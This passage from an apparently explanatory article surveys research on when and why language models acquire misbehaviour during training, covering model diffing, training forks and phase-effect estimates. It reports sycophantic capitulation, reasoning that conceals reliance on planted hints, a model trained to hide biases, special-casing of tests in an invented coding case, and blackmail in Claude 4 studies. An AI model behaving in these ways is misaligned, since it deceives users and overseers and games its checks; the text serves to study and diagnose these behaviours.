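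Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the preference data. In nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the better answer came from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model capitulated 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint had a capitulation rate of 35 percent after retraining on such pairs, but only 0.6 percent when the "better" and "worse" labels were swapped. Tülu 3's preference answers originally came from a pool of models. Replacing them with answers from the two Qwen models more than doubled Tülu 3's capitulation rate.

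This is stronger evidence than a comparison of released checkpoints, because the researchers changed the data and kept the starting model the same. It shows that preference training can cause capitulation, but not for the reason usually given, since no person had compared the answers in these pairs. The data also contained almost no examples of capitulation. Only 11 conversations had a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed the model wrongly giving in, so an investigator who searched for such examples would have wrongly ruled out the dataset as the cause.

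SmolLM3 doesn't seem to fit this explanation. One of its two preference datasets has the same pair of Qwen models in its name, yet the model's SycEval score fell during preference training. That dataset trained the model's reasoning mode, which Yang and colleagues had switched off for the test, so the effect may not have shown up in the score.

Yang and colleagues' second argument for blaming SFT is that models see far more SFT examples than preference pairs, from 7 times as many in Tülu 3 to 43 times as many in SmolLM3, and that the two kinds of data score about the same on an internal measure of sycophancy. But the number of examples is a poor guide to their effect. When Blank and colleagues used SFT to train Olmo 3 on the preferred answers alone, capitulation rose less than half as much as it did with DPO.

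### Sycophancy during pretraining

A comparison that starts with the finished base model can't show when in pretraining a behavior appeared. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lines through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining.

They wrote the model's first answer themselves, so that every checkpoint had the same position to defend. In one item, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is allergic to nuts. The transcript already contains the assistant's verdict, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Huang and Cai measure capitulation as

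S = (switching rate after disagreement) − (switching rate after a neutral remark)

Weak checkpoints often switch answers for no reason. Olmo 3 7B switched 46 percent of the time after a neutral remark at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and a simpler measure would have counted those switches as sycophancy.

In most model lines, both deference and capitulation were present before post-training, but when they began varied from line to line. S was already high in K2-Horizon 3.7B at the earliest public checkpoint. In Apertus v1 8B it stayed low through pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT. In Olmo 3 7B it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. The checkpoint that Yang and colleagues call Olmo 3's base model comes after this point, so some of what they attribute to pretraining may come from that instruction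 data.

From the base model to the released one, S changed by a median of 0.11, rising in some model lines and falling in others. This agrees with Yang and colleagues that sycophancy often doesn't start in post-training. It seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that base models rarely capitulate, but the tests differed. Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the model had chosen itself, while Huang and Cai challenged verdicts they had written for it. The model might never have given half of those verdicts, and it may drop such a verdict more easily.

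Post-training largely determined which questions a model gives in on. Huang and Cai listed the 20 percent of questions on which Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. A list made from its own DPO checkpoint was 90 percent correct, while one made from a different model with the same base was 50 percent correct. For most model lines, the base model's pattern predicted little of the final model's. Two models with the same base and similar average scores can therefore fail on different questions.

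### Unsafe answers and concealed hints

Other behaviors have changed direction between phases. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints harmful requests from two test sets and had a judge model mark the unsafe answers. Seven of the checkpoints come from the two main lines, Instruct and Think. Think is the line that reasons at length before answering.

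| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The unsafe rate fell sharply at SFT and rose at DPO in both lines. In the Instruct line, the rise was about 10 more unsafe answers out of 436 on SORRY-Bench, which could be chance, and about 49 more out of 1,200 on AILuminate, which is very unlikely to be chance. RL lowered three of the four rates and slightly raised the other.

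Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, studied whether Olmo 3 32B's reasoning discloses its use of a hint. They planted a wrong answer in data attached to each question, then counted how often the model chose that answer and, when it did, how often its reasoning left out the hint. They used 100 questions that every checkpoint could usually answer correctly without the hint, with 20 attempts at each.

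Among the attempts in which the model followed the hint, the concealment rate was 78 percent for the base model, 43 percent after SFT, 57 percent after DPO and 51 percent after RLVR. The drop from DPO to RLVR was not significant. After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed the conflict and said it would go with the planted one. After DPO, it more often built an argument that led to the planted answer.

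Dhoot and colleagues put little weight on the fall at SFT. To get answers from the base model, they had to present the questions as part of a document of worked solutions. The model then sometimes gave the planted answer without any reasoning, and these responses counted as concealment even though they contained no reasoning that could have concealed it.

The rise at DPO is better evidence about how the model explains itself than about how often it misleads. After DPO, the model followed hints in 15 percent of attempts, down from 19 percent. Multiplying this rate by the concealment rate suggests that the model followed a hint and concealed it in roughly 8 percent of all attempts after SFT, 9 percent after DPO and 5 percent at the end. In 76 percent of the final model's "concealed" cases, it mentioned the planted data somewhere in its reasoning but did not admit to relying on the answer in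 it.

### What else changes between phases

Comparing released checkpoints can't separate the effect of a phase's method from that of its data. For example, the Allen Institute trained five of Latif and colleagues' twelve checkpoints with RL directly from the Olmo 3 base model, but on different tasks. The base model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 39 percent. The rate was 10.3 percent for the checkpoint trained to follow instructions and 55.7 percent for the one trained on general tasks, so whether RL made the model less safe depended on the training tasks.

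A phase can also include steps that its name doesn't mention. Huang and Cai point out that Olmo 3's Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, so the change from the base model to Instruct SFT reflects two rounds of training on different data. SmolLM3's final model is a merge of its preference-trained checkpoint with another version trained for long documents. The last change in its SycEval score, from 48.0 to 42.6 percent, therefore came from averaging weights, not further training.

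The table of nine comparisons leaves out SmolLM3's midtraining, which came before SFT. The model's SycEval score was 65.9 percent for the base model, 24.5 percent after midtraining and 53.4 percent after SFT. SFT more than doubled the score of the midtraining checkpoint it started from, but it seems to have reduced sycophancy if the result is compared only with the base model.

Extending any of these results to other models is risky. Blank and colleagues found opposite effects of DPO in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, although the same institute made both. Yang and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and commercial developers use different data and much more RL.

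The SFT results are uncertain for another reason. Yang and colleagues note that frontier models, which had already been through preference training, wrote a sizable portion of the SFT examples for the three models they tested. Sycophancy could have spread through these examples, as references to goblins could have spread through OpenAI's SFT data. It would then be correct to date the sycophancy to SFT from the checkpoints, even though preference training at another company had caused it.

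## Comparing two checkpoints to see what changed

Retesting checkpoints and searching logs with a classifier both require a description of the misbehavior. An investigator without one can compare two checkpoints and look for any systematic difference. Researchers call this model diffing. The obvious pair is the checkpoints at either end of an onset interval. For the invented coding model, those are the April 9 and April 12 checkpoints, between which the rate of special-casing rose from 2 to 9 percent.

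Any two checkpoints differ in many ways, most of them unrelated to the misbehavior. Comparing them therefore produces a list of possible causes, which the investigator still has to test.

### Comparing answers

The simplest kind of diff uses only the models' outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model read each pair of answers and listed the differences. Software then grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables".

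They tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge model decided whether the behavior appeared and, if so, which model showed it more. This gives two measures:

frequency = (pairs where the behavior appears) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs where the predicted model shows it more) / (pairs where the behavior appears)

A score that combined accuracy and frequency would hide the difference between a rare but reliable sign and a common but weak one. When one of the models had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was 100 percent accurate but applied to only about 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4 percent).

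Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A separate "reader" model processes both sets of answers, and the method picks out features that are active more often on one set. The two methods' hypotheses scored about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest, but the language model's descriptions were usually more general. For example, between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported more use of tables, while the feature-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count showed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, a change Google had not documented.

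Both methods examine only the models' answers, so they can miss a tendency that the answers don't reveal. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume that the user is female. Both methods missed the assumption and instead reported shorter, less detailed answers, which were a real side effect of the training. The model never stated the assumption in its answers, and few of the prompts gave it any reason to. The choice of prompts therefore matters almost as much as in retesting, and rare behavior is just as easy to miss.

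### Comparing next-token predictions

Training can make a token more likely without making it likely enough to appear in a sampled answer. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for these smaller changes. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. When two checkpoints read the same text, the change for token v is

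Δ(v) = (logit of v in the later checkpoint) − (logit of v in the earlier one)

With the suggested settings, the program runs both checkpoints on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, it records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most between the two checkpoints, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded. This can work on text unrelated to the training because a model fine-tuned on baking documents, for example, may give "cake" a slightly higher score almost everywhere.

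Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 hidden biases. Other researchers had trained the model on invented claims about what reward models prefer, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and then to conceal the biases. The top tokens included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin", several chemical elements and many variants of "AI". Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. Spanish and multilingual texts produced color words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, so the choice of text still makes some difference.

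That result probably overstates what an auditor would learn, because Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases to match the tokens against. An auditor who saw only "Kotlin" would have a subject to investigate, but wouldn't know that the bias concerned nullable types in Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues also matched "Tech" to a bias toward urging users to keep up with technology, which would be hard to guess from the token. A habit like special-casing may be harder still to find this way, since it doesn't need distinctive vocabulary.

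A variant of the method groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about both cakes and code comments, one group was about baking and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents.

The two models must split text into tokens the same way, which checkpoints from one run usually do. For rare behavior, Kocher and colleagues describe a related method, logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between the models while generating text. This makes the behavior appear more often, but too much exaggeration makes the text incoherent.

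### Comparing internal features

An investigator with access to the weights can also compare activations using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary of features for two models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it for this purpose in 2024. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works and where the original version goes wrong.

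Both checkpoints process the same text, and the crosscoder learns to reconstruct their activations from a small number of active features. Feature j has one strength, fⱼ, for both checkpoints, but a separate direction in each. Leaving out constant terms,

earlier activations ≈ Σ fⱼ · eⱼ

later activations ≈ Σ fⱼ · lⱼ

where eⱼ and lⱼ are the feature's directions in the earlier and later checkpoints. Researchers call these decoder vectors, and their lengths, or norms, indicate how much each reconstruction relies on the feature. The decoder-norm criterion compares them:

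r = ½ · [1 + (‖lⱼ‖ − ‖eⱼ‖) / max(‖lⱼ‖, ‖eⱼ‖)]

A score of 1 means only the later checkpoint uses the feature, 0 means only the earlier one does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. Minder and colleagues count features above 0.9 as exclusive to the later checkpoint, those below 0.1 as exclusive to the earlier one, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. For example, a feature with a norm of 0.1 in the earlier checkpoint and 2 in the later one has a score of 0.975.

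A feature exclusive to the later checkpoint might seem to be a concept that training added. In the original crosscoder, it often wasn't.

### Features that only look new

The original crosscoder penalizes each active feature in proportion to the sum of its norms in the two checkpoints, to keep the number of active features small. If a feature matters less in the earlier checkpoint, the penalty can shrink its norm there to zero even though that checkpoint still uses it.

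The penalty can also split one concept into two features. Suppose both checkpoints represent a concept equally strongly, with a norm of 1 in each. The crosscoder could learn one shared feature, or two features that are always active together, each exclusive to one checkpoint. The split would make the concept look new in the later checkpoint. Whether training discourages this split depends on how it limits the active features.

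| How training limits active features | Cost of one shared feature | Cost of two exclusive features |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of the norms | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty on the joint norm | √2, about 1.41 | 2 |
| Fixed budget of active features (BatchTopK) | 1 place | 2 places |

The original penalty is the same in both cases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which the joint norm produced no exclusive features. The number of "new" features can therefore depend heavily on the choice of penalty, which has nothing to do with the models.

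To check whether a feature is specific to the later model, Minder and colleagues calculate the scaling factor that best fits it to each model's activations, then divide the earlier model's factor by the later model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the later model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They also apply this check separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, which distinguishes split concepts from shrunken ones.

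In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original method labeled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed these checks. BatchTopK largely avoided both problems. Its exclusive features included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

Even a better crosscoder can misidentify an old feature as new. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating exclusive features as hypotheses.

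### Testing what a feature does

Crosscoders can also miss the change that matters. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction of all the activations, and a narrow change in behavior may affect only a tiny part of them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a second objective, which is to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

delta loss = ‖(later − earlier) − Σ fⱼ · (lⱼ − eⱼ)‖²

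They reserve 20 percent of the dictionary for shared features and leave those out of this sum, so that only the remaining features can explain the difference. They also have each model answer ordinary prompts, then run both models on all the answers, which amplifies differences from the fine-tuning.

The method found a relevant feature in all ten test models, each of which researchers had deliberately given a narrow behavior, such as giving bad advice, repeating a false fact, hiding a secret word or preferring cats. An earlier method that also reserves shared features succeeded on six of the models, and BatchTopK crosscoders without the delta loss succeeded on at most five.

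A feature counted as a success only if it passed a causal check called steering, in which researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes, or subtract it. The text that activated the feature most strongly also had to fit the behavior. In one case, the base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed after Kassem and colleagues added the feature. In models trained on harmful advice, subtracting the main feature reduced misaligned answers. Adding it to the original models had a stronger effect, producing misaligned answers.

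The result in the original models matters for dating because it suggests that fine-tuning made them use something they could already represent. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can also produce a behavior through a route the model doesn't normally use, so the result isn't conclusive.

As a further check, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model. Every feature not reserved as shared scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on their version of the norm criterion, where 0.5 also means shared, so the method doesn't find differences between identical models. But successive checkpoints from a real training run are never identical, and this test can't show which of their differences matter.

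### Placebo comparisons

A model's activations change during training even when the behavior under investigation does not. An investigator comparing two checkpoints therefore needs a control, like the placebo group in a drug trial, to tell which changes would have happened anyway.

Ciaperoni and colleagues compared a copy of their small model trained on bad medical advice with a control copy trained on good advice. In the bad-advice copy, the third-to-last layer had changed most from the original model. When they replaced that layer's activations with the original model's as the copy wrote its answers, it recommended urgent care 11.8 percentage points more often, which partly reversed the effect of the bad advice. The same replacement didn't significantly increase the rate in the good-advice copy, and replacing an early layer's activations in the bad-advice copy had no significant effect.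 When they did the reverse, putting the bad-advice copy's activations into the original model, the original model recommended urgent care 18.3 points less often.

Eight of the 20 features that changed most had become weaker during training. None of those eight were among the 20 most active features in the bad-advice copy, so an investigator who looked only for strong features in that copy would have missed them.

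Without such a copy, an investigator can use other checkpoints from the same run as placebos. If the rate of special-casing was 2 percent on both April 6 and April 9, for example, the investigator can compare those two checkpoints the same way as April 9 and April 12. If answers became longer in both periods, the extra length is probably general drift. A feature that responds to test files and grew stronger only in the second period is a more likely cause of the special-casing. Both pairs should span the same number of training steps and come from the same phase, and several placebo pairs will show how much drift varies.

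This kind of placebo comparison can wrongly rule out a real cause. A measured rate can look flat while the underlying tendency rises steadily, as in the earlier log-odds example, so the cause may be at work in both periods. The comparison can also fail to rule out unrelated changes. If engineers added new coding environments on April 10, everything those environments taught the model would appear only in the second period, whether or not it contributed to the misbehavior. A fork that left those environments out would be a stricter control.

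### When trait directions form

Researchers have also followed individual directions through training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Because a base model doesn't follow instructions, they described a character named Alex, who might be cruel or harmless, and had the model continue the description. A judge model kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. The trait's direction, or persona vector, is then

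v = (mean activations with the trait) − (mean activations with its opposite)

They tested each vector by adding it to a model's activations and measuring how much more strongly the trait appeared in its answers.

Useful vectors formed within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. The evil vector's effect leveled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the fully post-trained model. In Apertus 8B, the vectors were present at the first public checkpoint, 1.4 percent into pretraining, but evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

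The directions may have formed before the 0.22 percent mark, which is only the latest possible date. At earlier checkpoints, the model couldn't write enough coherent text showing the traits for the researchers to calculate a vector. The directions also kept changing, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 would mean the same direction and unrelated directions would usually be close to 0. The content of the traits changed too, with sadism becoming more common in the evil continuations early in pretraining.

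A model that predicts stories and arguments needs to represent cruel characters, whether or not it ever behaves like them, so this doesn't mean that Olmo 3 became evil in the first 0.22 percent of its training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that a vector could steer strongly even if it came from a checkpoint that rarely produced the trait when prompted.

Later changes in a vector's effect don't reliably date the behavior either. In Olmo 3 7B, the sycophantic vector had less effect after DPO than after SFT, yet Blank and colleagues found that the model gave in to users' objections more often after DPO. The two measures may capture different kinds of sycophancy. It's also possible that the unsteered model, which is the baseline for measuring the vector's effect, was already more sycophantic after DPO, so the vector could add less.

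Barez and colleagues give grokking as a clear example of an internal change that comes before a behavioral one. The network gradually develops a general solution while it still relies on memorized answers, and its performance on new problems jumps only when the general solution takes over. Different parts of a network can also take over a task while performance stays the same, so an internal change may have no matching change in behavior.

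An investigator can still use a trait direction to study the onset of misbehavior by measuring how active the direction is on problems that bring the misbehavior out. They should recalculate the direction at each checkpoint, because a direction taken from one checkpoint fits the others less well. Its apparent activity could fall just because the model now represents the trait differently.

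## From date to cause: forks, skipped phases and estimated effects

A habit can become much more common during RL without RL being its only cause, as special-casing did in the invented case. Attributing the habit to RL therefore requires evidence about how the model would have behaved without it.

### The effect of a phase

In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang and colleagues define the effect of a training phase as

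effect = (final model's behavior) − (its behavior if the phase's updates had not happened)

with all other training left in place. An investigator can measure the first term. The second describes a model that doesn't exist, so they have to train that model or estimate how it would behave.

This effect can differ greatly from the change in the misbehavior's rate during the phase. In the invented case, the student projects barely raised the rate of special-casing during midtraining, but they had a large effect on the final rate because they led to the attempts that RL rewarded.

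Later training can also erase what a model learned in an earlier phase. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured this with 32 small GPT-2 models. For each of eight random seeds, they trained four copies that were identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, they replaced one of the batch's 256 rows of text for three of the copies, using a different 194-token passage for each. Fifty steps later, the copies that had seen a prose passage predicted it better than copies that had seen another one. By the end of training, this advantage was no longer detectable.

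Only one of the two prose passages gives good evidence that the advantage faded. For a passage about an invented person, the advantage fell from 0.039 to about 0.010 nats (a unit of prediction error), and the final test could reliably detect a difference of 0.025. For a passage about a real person, the advantage started at 0.044, but the final test could reliably detect only differences of 0.079 or more. The copies' weights stayed apart, at 44 percent of the distance between models trained from different seeds, so a lasting change in the weights doesn't imply a lasting change in behavior.

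The definition doesn't specify what, if anything, replaces the skipped phase. A model that skips SFT and goes straight to RL may never special-case tests simply because it can't follow the instructions. Replacing only the suspicious part of the phase, such as one dataset or one reward, is usually more informative than skipping the whole phase.

### Forking a training run

The most direct test is a fork, in which engineers restore a checkpoint from before the onset, change one thing and continue training. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test pretraining data with forks. Researchers choose test questions on which the model shows the behavior, search the training text for documents that might explain it, and alter those documents. They then restore the weights and optimizer state from just before the model was trained on the documents, and repeat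 the training with the rest of the data in the same order.

For example, a model may know that Paris is the capital of France because it read documents that mention both. To test this, engineers could remove one of the two names from each of those documents. In experiments on factual knowledge and gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues found that the documents they could identify only partly explained the behavior. They point out that a cause need not be the only one. If a fork reduced special-casing from 9 to 6 percent, the altered data would be partly responsible, and the investigator would still have to explain the remaining 6 percent.

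In the invented case, engineers could restore the last checkpoint before RL, fix the grader so that hard-coded answers earn no reward, and run RL again on the same tasks in the same order. Restoring the April 9 checkpoint would take less compute, but the first week of bad rewards would already have shaped it. They would also need a control fork with the original grader, since a rerun may not match the original run even if nothing changes. To test the effect of the student projects, they would have to go back to March, replace the projects with other code, and repeat midtraining and everything after it.

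In RL, the two forks soon train on different rollouts, because each model generates its own. This difference is part of the reward's effect, so engineers shouldn't try to prevent it.

A fork experiment repeats part of the training once per seed for each version being compared. Repeating Olmo 3's nine days of post-training eight times with a suspicious reward and eight times without it would occupy the same computers for 144 days. Engineers can save money by stopping the forks soon after the onset or using a smaller model, but then they have to assume the result also holds for the full run.

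### Why one fork is not enough

Two forks can end up behaving very differently by chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an arithmetic puzzle and rewarded only correct answers. They measured failure disclosure, or how often a model admits that an attempt failed. Over 20 runs of the same procedure with different seeds, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34 to 49 percent, but failure disclosure ranged from 26 to 90 percent.

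Much of this divergence could arise late in training. Feng and colleagues ran ten continuations from one saved state halfway through RL, varying only the random sampling of later rollouts. The final rate of failure disclosure ranged from 11 to 88 percent. That was the widest spread in eight such tests, whose median standard deviation was 10 percentage points. Even a change in how the computer split up each batch, which affects only rounding errors, could move the final rate from 19 to 85 percent.

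If s is the standard deviation between runs and n is the number of runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

s · √(2/n)

With s at 10 points and one run of each version, the standard error is about 14 points, so a 20-point drop after fixing the grader would be weak evidence. Eight runs of each version reduce the standard error to 5 points. In the 20 full runs, s was about 19 points, so eight runs of each version would leave a standard error of about 9 points.

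The spread between runs depends on the behavior. When the training data didn't determine where a model should write "Thanks for the question", the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90 percent. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly by the end of training. Special-casing that earns reward may therefore need fewer seeds than a behavior that doesn't affect reward. These were small models on simple tasks, and Feng and colleagues did not see as large a spread in smaller tests of the Gemma and Phi model families.

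Because training involves chance, RL's effect on one particular model can differ from the effect the same RL would usually have. Developers can estimate the usual effect by running forks with several seeds, and that estimate matters more for deciding what to repair before the next run. But a released model may misbehave partly because of bad luck in training, and then comparing averages can't fully explain its misbehavior.

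### Estimating an effect without retraining

Zhang and colleagues' method estimates a phase's effect on one particular model without retraining it. It calculates how much of each update's change to the weights remained at the end of training. It also tracks changes in momentum, a running total of recent gradients that influences the next update.

Let Δθ and Δv be small differences in the weights and momentum just before a later step. After the step, they become

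Δθ′ = Δθ − η(H + λ)Δθ − ημΔv

Δv′ = (H + λ)Δθ + μΔv

where η is the learning rate, μ controls how much momentum carries over, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. H is the curvature of the training loss on that step's data, and it determines how strongly the data push back against a change in the weights. Starting with the change made at step t and applying these formulas through the final step gives E(t), the part of that change left in the final weights. The estimate for the whole phase is

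estimated effect = Σ ∇γ · E(t)

summed over every step t in the phase. Here γ measures the behavior, for instance as the log-probability of a special-cased solution, and ∇γ is its gradient, which describes how γ responds to small changes in the final weights.

For example, suppose a model has only one weight and no momentum, and every later step shrinks a difference in that weight by 10 percent. If an update moved the weight by 0.5, a difference of about 0.06 would remain after 20 more steps. If γ rises by 3 for each unit increase in the weight, the update's estimated effect is about 0.18.

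Since E(t) doesn't depend on γ, engineers can calculate it once and reuse it for any number of behaviors. But they need the weights and momentum at every step, along with the training settings and data to recompute the curvature. Checkpoints saved every few hundred steps aren't enough, although Zhang and colleagues suggest an approximate reconstruction from major checkpoints may be possible.

The full calculation is also far too large for a modern language model, because a model with 7 billion weights requires matrices with 14 billion rows and columns. Treating each layer separately or studying only a small adapter makes the matrices smaller. The largest language model in the running-time tests was Pythia-410M, with about 788,000 trainable adapter weights. Saving the necessary records made its training only about 10 percent slower, but it made full training of a small image model take roughly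 three to six times as long.

To check the estimates, Zhang and colleagues trained models in three phases, then retrained them with one phase skipped. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and actual effects.

| Task | Model | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair color in photographs | ResNet-18 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity of comments | Gemma 3 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
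| Heart enlargement in X-rays | DenseNet-121 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These correlations compare effects on different test examples within each phase. A high correlation means that the method can identify which examples a phase affected most. An investigator dividing responsibility between phases also needs the sizes of the effects. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that those are right, because estimates that were all ten times too small would have the same correlation.

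Zhang and colleagues ran a more practical test on the toxicity model, which could learn to associate religious words with toxic comments. They divided its training into ten stages and estimated how much each contributed to this association. The association weakened when they retrained the model without the three stages that seemed to strengthen it most, and grew stronger when they instead left out the two that seemed to counteract it. The method was less useful when they scattered poisoned examples evenly through an image model's training, because every batch then looked similar.

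The method works best for small changes late in training. Zhang and colleagues prove that its error is at most

½ · L · D² · e^(2ηΛn)

where D is the total size of the changes made during the phase, n is the number of steps from the start of the phase to the end of training, and Λ reflects how unstable the training is. L is a constant for the run that also depends on the behavior measure, and η is now the highest learning rate used. The limit quadruples if D doubles, and it can grow exponentially with n. For all of pretraining, it would probably be too large to be useful.

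RL poses a further problem because the formulas carry each change forward through the data the model actually saw, but if a phase had not happened, the model would have written different rollouts in later RL. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on fixed datasets. Their formulas are also for stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while developers usually train language models with variants of the Adam optimizer.

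### When two phases act together

Suppose that a model misbehaves 30 percent of the time after both SFT and RL, but never if it skips either phase.

| | RL skipped | RL included |
|---|---|---|
| SFT skipped | 0% | 0% |
| SFT included | 0% | 30% |

The model misbehaves 30 percent of the time, and skipping either SFT or RL brings that to zero, so each phase has an effect of 30 points. Both figures are correct even though they sum to 60, because the misbehavior required both phases. Each effect measures what would change if that phase alone were missing, so the two can't be read as shares of the blame.

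A method that adds up the effects of individual steps, as Zhang and colleagues' does, can't fully describe this case. If it correctly gave each phase an effect of 30 points, it would predict that skipping both would remove 60 points, leaving a rate of −30 percent. Giving each phase 15 points instead would make the total right but the prediction for skipping just one phase wrong.

The opposite problem arises when either SFT or RL alone would produce the behavior. Skipping one phase would then change nothing, because the other would still produce it. An investigator who tested the phases one at a time would find that each had an effect of zero, and could wrongly rule out both.

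A developer can detect such interactions by training all four combinations of the two suspect phases, each with several seeds. Three suspect phases would give eight combinations, so it helps to narrow the list first. If both phases are necessary, the developer can repair whichever is easier to fix. MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment seems to be a real example, since documents about cheating did not cause broad misalignment until the model also learned to cheat in RL.

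### The same documents at different times

The effect of a dataset can also depend on when the model trains on it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. Some models were trained on the documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, some only in midtraining, and some only in a short phase afterward. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often each model chose the misaligned one.

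The baseline model, which was trained without synthetic documents, chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time before post-training. Including documents about well-behaved AI throughout training reduced this to 9 percent, while including documents about badly behaved AI increased it to 51 percent. Both kinds of documents changed the base model's choices most when they were included late in training.

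After post-training, the advantage of late documents was less clear. Models that had seen the good documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for those that had seen them only at the end. The model that had seen the bad documents throughout now chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline, a reversal of their earlier effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in post-training. Bad documents seen late could still make the model more misaligned after post-training.

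This is only partly a test of timing, because the amount of data also differed. Models that saw the documents throughout training received about 5.5 billion tokens of them, and the others received about 500 million. The two late groups saw the same documents, but these made up about 1 percent of the midtraining data and half of the final-phase data, so concentration could explain some of the difference. Each model took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, which was too much computing for Tice and colleagues to repeat the runs with other seeds.

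Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that the best timing also depends on how the finished model generates text. They added safety data to the pretraining of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the beginning, after 20 percent of the tokens or after 60 percent. With ordinary sampling, the base models that got safety data from 20 or 60 percent onward were safest. With a search method that discards text the model is likely to label as unsafe, starting at the beginning worked best. An earlier start also meant more safety data, so this experiment doesn't isolate timing either. An investigator comparing forks should generate text the same way the deployed model does, since another method could change which fork looks safer.

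### Eliminating explanations for blackmail

Anthropic's study of blackmail in Claude 4 relied on elimination. Kutasov and colleagues favored the explanation that a gap in safety training had left habits from pretraining in place, over two alternatives, bad incentives in the behavioral training and bad generalization from other training.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the first explanation by running a smaller version of post-training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller Claude model. They report in their shorter account of the work that the rate of misaligned behavior fell slightly and then leveled off early. If this training had encouraged blackmail, the rate should have risen. The result is fairly good evidence against the first explanation, though full post-training could have had a different effect on a larger model.

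The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small model different starting data, then trained them all with RL. The better-aligned versions kept their lead, and alignment continued to improve. But this RL used only environments that teach harmlessness, which the researchers chose as the most likely to reduce misalignment. If RL on coding or other tasks had caused the blackmail, these runs would not have shown it.

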